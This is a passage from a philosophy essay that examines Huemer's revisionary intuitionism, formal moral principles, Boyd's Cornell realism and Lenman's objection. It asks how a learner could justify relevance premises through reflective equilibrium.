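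Huemer argues that emotion, culture, evolution and self-interest mainly distort judgments about specific kinds of behaviour, such as incest or killing infants. It is hard to see how natural selection or upbringing could have favoured a belief in principle 6.

Abstract principles have their own weakness, because people often accept them after thinking only about typical cases. For example, the generalisation that an effect would not have happened without its cause seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins shoot at a man and the first bullet to arrive kills him. Without that bullet, the other would have killed him. People who hear this example give up the generalisation without protest, but they call Stuart Rachels's proposed counterexamples to transitivity (principle 1) paradoxical. Huemer takes this as a sign that they understand why "better than" must be transitive.

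By this standard, principle 4 is doubtful. Suppose either of two drugs would kill a patient if she took it alone, but the two together would cure her. It is wrong to give her either drug alone but right to give her both, and this does not seem paradoxical. Huemer also states a more careful version: if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B given that one does A, then it is wrong to do both. The drugs are not a counterexample to this version, because a doctor who has given one drug ought to give the other. But people can evidently find a formal principle plausible before they have thought of the exceptions.

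Huemer uses the careful version to challenge the view that it can be wrong to harm one person even when this benefits someone else slightly more. Suppose two acts affect Maya and Tom as follows:

| Act | Effect on Maya | Effect on Tom |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

By the formal principle, if each act is a wrongful harm whether or not the other happens, it is wrong to do both. Yet doing both makes Maya and Tom better off and leaves nobody worse off. Someone who believes in such wrongful harms can reply that B is no longer a wrongful harm once A has happened, because Tom then gains overall. She can also reject the principle, or insist that doing both is wrong. So the principle produces a conflict set with several possible repairs, and Huemer agrees that formal intuitions alone cannot produce a substantive moral theory.

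Formal intuitions don't supply relevance premises either. Principle 2 applies only to cases that are exactly alike, and the pole and trapdoor cases are not. In a blog post also called *Revisionary Intuitionism*, the principle covers things that are "descriptively identical in all relevant respects". This version applies to many more pairs, but a learner can't use it without already knowing which respects are relevant.

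Huemer has another way to decide which judgments to discount. He says that if someone has good evidence that biology or culture produced her belief that incest is wrong, she has a reason not to rely on the belief, although she has no evidence that incest is permissible. He thinks the evidence about the belief's origin can be entirely non-moral. But natural selection also produced eyesight, which is reliable. Huemer explains the difference by saying that accurate beliefs about the world help people to reproduce, while accurate beliefs about what is good need not. This assumes that what is good differs from what helps people reproduce. Almost everyone would accept this assumption, but it is a moral one, as Vavova's dilemma shows.

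Huemer also argues that people can discover the truth even if most of their moral judgments are wrong. Suppose six witnesses to a robbery report the getaway car's number plate without consulting one another. Two give the same number, and the other four each give a different one. At least four witnesses are wrong, but a detective can be confident in the number given twice, because the chance of any two witnesses picking the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. Huemer suggests that correct moral judgments will likewise fit together, while incorrect ones will mostly conflict with them and with each other.

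This comparison is too favourable to moral judgments. There are about two billion possible number plates of that length, but a moral question often has only two possible answers, so two people who guess will agree half the time. Witnesses who were all looking at the wrong car would also agree. Huemer partly allows for this by recommending that people distrust judgments that favour themselves, their own society or their reproductive success. Those recommendations rely on assumptions about morality, so we still need moral premises even if the remaining judgments agree.

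### Correcting theory and method together

A learner could try to do without moral intuitions altogether. *Quick Objections to Greene's Argument* defends a version of Greene's indirect route that relies only on the general limits of fast mental processes, so it needs no premise about any particular factor. The paper acknowledges that the argument extends to a wide range of moral judgments that people haven't inferred from anything else, which seems to make ethics impossible. It replies that a similar objection would once have seemed just as convincing in physics. But physicists who stopped trusting their intuitions could test their theories by observation, and it isn't obvious what moral philosophers could use instead.

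In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, the best-known statement of Cornell realism, Boyd (1988) answers that they can use observation too. He argues that scientists never had a secure starting point either. They use theories to design instruments, and then use the instruments to improve the theories. Someone with a rough idea of how heat affects mercury can build a thermometer, use it to learn more about heat, and then correct the thermometer. The original theory need not be very accurate for this to work, as long as it is approximately true in the right respects. The seventeenth-century theory that matter consists of tiny particles was far from the truth, but chemists could build on it.

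Boyd thinks reflective equilibrium can work in the same way in ethics. A learner would begin with a rough list of irrelevant factors and use it to discount some judgments. The learner would then look for principles that fit the remaining judgments, and use these principles to correct the list. The learner would not have to prove in advance that any factor on the list is irrelevant, so Rini's regress would become a series of improvements.

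Boyd acknowledges that the process requires starting beliefs that are close enough to the truth. He appeals to a theory of goodness to argue that people's moral beliefs have been close enough. On this theory, goodness consists of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, together with the social arrangements that help these goods support one another. People can learn about their needs from experience. Boyd thinks, for example, that the first democracies gave people insights that helped them see how wrong slavery was.

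But a learner would be relying on a substantive moral view if it used this theory to show that its starting beliefs were roughly right. Boyd presents the theory as a plausible example and doesn't try to defend it against rivals. His argument therefore explains how moral knowledge could grow if people already had some, but it doesn't show that they have any.

Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, argues that ethics also lacks the kind of success that makes science convincing. He imagines telling Plato and Aristotle about aeroplanes and modern medicine. They would conclude that our science had got something right, because they would know how hard these things are to achieve. But if we told them that slavery is illegal almost everywhere and that democracy has spread, Aristotle, who approved of slavery, might be unimpressed, and Plato, who deplored democracy, would be appalled.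 We call these changes progress because they fit our present moral beliefs. If people had increasingly come to approve of slavery, they would have called that progress too.

A learner could have the same problem. Suppose two learners receive the ratings from the earlier example, in which people rate an act's wrongness as 8 when the victim has a name and 4 when she doesn't. One learner starts by assuming that names are irrelevant, so it treats the difference as an error and adopts principles that don't mention names. Those principles then support its assumption. The other assumes that identified people have stronger claims, treats the difference as accurate, and adopts principles that support that assumption. Both become more coherent, but neither gains independent evidence for its assumption, as engineers do when an aeroplane flies.

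Factual discoveries can correct some starting assumptions. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people lack the capacity to deliberate and are better off under a master. He could have learned, without first accepting modern moral beliefs, that he was wrong about the people his society enslaved. But learning this would have undermined his defence of slavery only because he already thought that the capacity to deliberate mattered. No similar discovery is likely to settle whether being identified by name gives someone a stronger claim to be helped.

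A learner could instead repeat the process from several different starting lists and see which relevance premises it reaches every time. Agreement would not prove these premises are true, since all the lists would come from people, who may share the same errors. But if the learner reached a premise only by assuming it at the start, it would have little reason to use that premise to overrule anyone's judgment.
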